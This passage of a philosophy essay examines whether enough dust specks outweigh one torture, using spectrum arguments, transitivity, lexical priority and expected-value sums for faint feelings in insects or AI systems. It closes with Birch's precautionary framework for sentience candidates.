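Yudkowsky then asked whether it would be worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for 3^^^3 people to each get a dust speck. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. It is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The specks have no further effects, such as causing a car crash.

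Yudkowsky (2008), in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, argues that the specks are worse than the torture, although many people feel certain of the opposite. On this view, the same harm is exactly twice as bad when it happens to two people who never meet as when it happens to one, no matter how many others are suffering elsewhere. Enough specks must then be worse than any finite harm. Yudkowsky also argues that people's sense of how bad something is barely responds to numbers. In one survey, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. Feelings that change so little between 1 and 57 are unlikely to be a good guide to 3^^^3.

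### From torture to specks in small steps

There is also an argument that does not assume that harms add up exactly. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, presents it with hot water. One person is in water at 200 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit, about 93 °C), which is torture. It would be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, since each of them suffers almost exactly as much. It would be worse again for 10,000 people to be in water at 199.98 degrees. After n steps there are

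100ⁿ people in water at 200 − 0.01n degrees.

Suppose that water at 110 degrees is only mildly uncomfortable. Reaching that temperature takes 9,000 steps, and the number of people is then 100⁹⁰⁰⁰, or a 1 followed by 18,000 zeros. If each step makes things worse, these people's combined mild discomfort is worse than the torture. With enough further steps, each person's discomfort becomes as slight as that caused by a dust speck.

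The argument's first premise, which Bentham's Bulldog calls Replacement, is that making a pain very slightly weaker while inflicting it on vastly more people makes things worse. The second, transitivity, is that if outcome A is worse than B, which is in turn worse than C, then A must also be worse than C. This links the steps into a chain.

Rejecting transitivity, as some philosophers do, has strange results. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. They would end up with C again, three pennies poorer. There are ways to block such trades, but Bentham's Bulldog objects that they make a choice between two things depend on past trades or on what trades will be available later.

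Anyone who thinks no number of specks can be worse than torture will probably reject Replacement. They must then say that, at some temperature, a drop of a hundredth of a degree makes a difference that no number of extra people can outweigh. Bentham's Bulldog makes this harder to accept by also varying the length of the pain. The series starts with a ten-minute pain and repeatedly shortens it by one second, each time inflicting it on 100,000 times as many people. Once the pain lasts only a second, it is replaced with a ten-minute pain that is imperceptibly weaker. If each of these changes makes things worse, so does the whole series. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that shortening a pain by a second can make up for inflicting it on 100,000 times as many people, or that a pain can become imperceptibly weaker and hundreds of times longer without getting worse.

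A premise can seem true of every pair of neighbours in a series and still fail somewhere along it. Each step in this argument seems true, but so did each step in the argument about the eighty plates, which concluded that a painfully hot plate did not hurt. People know the last plate hurts because they can touch it. They have no comparable knowledge that a vast number of specks is less bad than torture, only a strong impression about numbers they cannot picture.

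### Pains that outrank any number of lesser ones

People who hold on to that impression usually say that some pains are worse than any number of lesser ones. Philosophers call this lexical priority. It ranks pains the way a dictionary orders words, with every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

One reader of Bentham's Bulldog used a comparison with physics to defend the view that no number of dust specks can outweigh a torture. A single gamma ray can knock an electron loose, but a trillion radio waves cannot. The reader also pointed out that a dust speck activates nerve fibres for touch, whereas torture activates nociceptors. But a mild burn activates nociceptors too, so the difference in fibres would separate specks from mild burns, not mild burns from agony, and enough mild burns could still outweigh a torture. To rule that out, there would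 have to be a break at a much higher intensity, and whether pain changes abruptly at any intensity is uncertain.

Some readers of *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* objected to adding up the specks, because a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are separate events and nobody experiences the total. But nobody experiences the total of two tortures in different cities either, and two are surely worse than one. The objection is stronger when the choice is between one person who would lose a great deal and many who would each hardly notice. It could be a reason to give priority to whoever has the most at stake, but it doesn't show that each speck counts for nothing.

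Lexical priority also has a problem with risk. Bentham's Bulldog borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which one can either save everyone on Earth from painfully stubbing a toe or remove an extremely small chance that one person will be tortured. If preventing any chance of torture outranks preventing any number of stubbed toes, one should remove the tiny risk and let billions of people stub their toes. Since almost every action slightly changes someone's risk of agony, mild pains would almost never affect a decision. Yudkowsky makes the same point about two tiers of value, saying that the lower tier "would simply vanish in any equation".

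A defender could ignore very small risks, say any below one in a million. But if people take a risk of one in a million on a million separate occasions, the chance that the harm happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The defender would have to assess whole policies instead of single choices, and decide how many choices belong to one policy. This may be possible, but it makes the view much less simple than it first seems.

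Whether or not agony outranks mild pain, mild pain can still matter when no agony is at stake. Someone who can straighten a child's sock without troubling anyone has a reason to do it. Denying this requires the stronger claim that feelings below a certain level count for nothing. Klocksiem's threshold between discomfort and genuine pain is a somewhat weaker claim, since discomfort could have a different kind of value from pain and still count for something.

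### A billion faint feelings

Simple animals and machines raise the same problem as dust specks, because there may be a great many of them and each may feel very little. Suppose there are a billion simple systems, each with a 1% chance of feeling something a thousandth as bad as an hour's headache. Multiplying these numbers gives the expected total:

1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10,000 headache-hours.

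If only the total matters, that is as bad as 10,000 people each having a headache for an hour, or one person having a headache for almost fourteen months. Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference.

| Chance that each system feels something | Badness, as a share of an hour's headache | Expected headache-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1/10,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 1/100 | 1,000,000 |
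| 1% | 1/1,000, but anything under 1/100 counts for nothing | 0 |

With the threshold in the last row, the total would be zero even if there were a trillion systems and it were certain that all of them felt something.

The threshold has this effect only because the example assumes that any feeling is faint. Suppose instead that if a system feels anything, there is a 99% chance that the feeling is a thousandth as bad as the headache and a 1% chance that it is half as bad. The expected total is then 59,900 headache-hours. Ignoring the faint feelings lowers it only to 50,000, because most of the expected harm comes from the small chance of a worse feeling. So even someone who is sure that slight discomfort does not matter should be cautious about simple systems, unless they are also sure that those systems feel nothing stronger.

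It also matters what the threshold applies to. A feeling a thousandth as bad as an hour's headache could be a faint ache that lasts an hour, or 3.6 seconds of the headache at full strength. A threshold for intensity would exclude the faint ache but might include the brief headache. The threshold should not apply to expected badness, because a 1% chance of a full headache has an expected badness of a hundredth of a headache, but anyone who gets the headache feels all of it.

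The figure of 10,000 may also be misleading about what would happen. If the systems are all of the same kind, probably either all of them can feel or none can. There would then be a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of a million headache-hours, with almost no chance of anything near 10,000.

The chance of feeling and the badness of the feeling are both guesses, and tenfold errors in either would not be surprising. Nobody has a method for assigning a 1% chance of feeling to a simple system, or for comparing the strength of its feelings with a person's. The number of systems is easier to estimate for animals such as farmed insects, which people can count or weigh, but it is uncertain for AI. If someone runs two copies of a program, for example, it is not obvious what the second copy adds morally. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) list as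 open questions how to count the AI systems at risk of suffering, how to judge the size of their suffering, and how to weigh it against that of people or animals.

The calculation still helps show which assumption people disagree about. Two people who agree that there are a billion systems might disagree about how likely each one is to feel anything, and more evidence about nervous systems could bring them closer. That evidence could not help if they disagreed instead about whether faint feelings matter morally.

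### What Birch's framework does with mildness

Birch offers a way to make policy without first settling these numbers. He separates sentience candidates, such as crabs and adult insects, from investigation priorities, such as spiders. An investigation priority does not yet have enough evidence behind it to be a candidate, but further research could plausibly make it one, and people already affect it in ways that might then call for precautions. People should consider precautions for candidates now, while the most urgent task for investigation priorities is to gather evidence.

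Birch's framework begins with a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, meaning suffering that comes from an indefensible activity or from a failure to take proportionate precautions. Birch adds that it is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Birch favours judging proportionality through democratic processes such as citizens' panels, ideally of at least 150 people. The panel would ask whether a proposed measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies.

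In the headache calculation, any chance of feeling above zero adds something to the total. Birch instead requires positive evidence of sentience, not just an inability to rule it out. He does not count a spinal cord separated from the brain as a candidate for sentience, because no theory with enough evidence behind it implies that it can feel. Pflüger's headless frogs would therefore get no precautions, although a calculation that gave them a one-in-a-million chance of feeling would give them some weight.

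Birch's definition of sentience sets no minimum strength for a feeling, so an animal that could feel nothing worse than a faint itch would be sentient. Mildness therefore doesn't affect whether a being is a sentience candidate, but it does matter when people decide what to do. For Birch, whether a precaution is proportionate depends partly on the reasons for the activity and any evidence about how severe the suffering is and how long it lasts. Stunning crabs before boiling them could be worthwhile even if there were only a realistic possibility that they suffer severely, but an expensive stunning machine might not be if the most they could feel were a slight irritation.

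Birch also allows that the right response may be to do nothing. If researchers found enough evidence to count microscopic dust mites as sentience candidates, people might still decide that no measure to help them was proportionate.

The framework leaves unclear whether its duty to avoid causing gratuitous *suffering* covers the mildest unpleasant feelings. In ordinary speech, a person with a rubbing sock isn't suffering. If the word covers every unpleasant experience, the duty applies even to the discomfort of a dust speck. If it covers only more serious ones, there is a threshold that still has to be specified.

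In practice, there is rarely enough evidence to give mildness much weight. Nobody can yet measure how strongly an insect feels, so a company that farms insects has little evidence for arguing that any pain they feel is too slight to justify changing its methods. Birch proposes that such companies should need a licence, on condition that they follow a code of good practice and, where necessary, pay for research to develop one. That research could examine how strongly insects feel as well as whether they feel anything.

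Evidence about how strong a feeling is would not settle how much faint feelings matter. Birch thinks there is often, perhaps always, no suitable common scale for weighing the harms and benefits of a precaution, and that panels should therefore make these judgements. Two panels could hear the same evidence about farmed insects and reach opposite decisions if one gave slight discomfort no weight and the other added up every instance of it.
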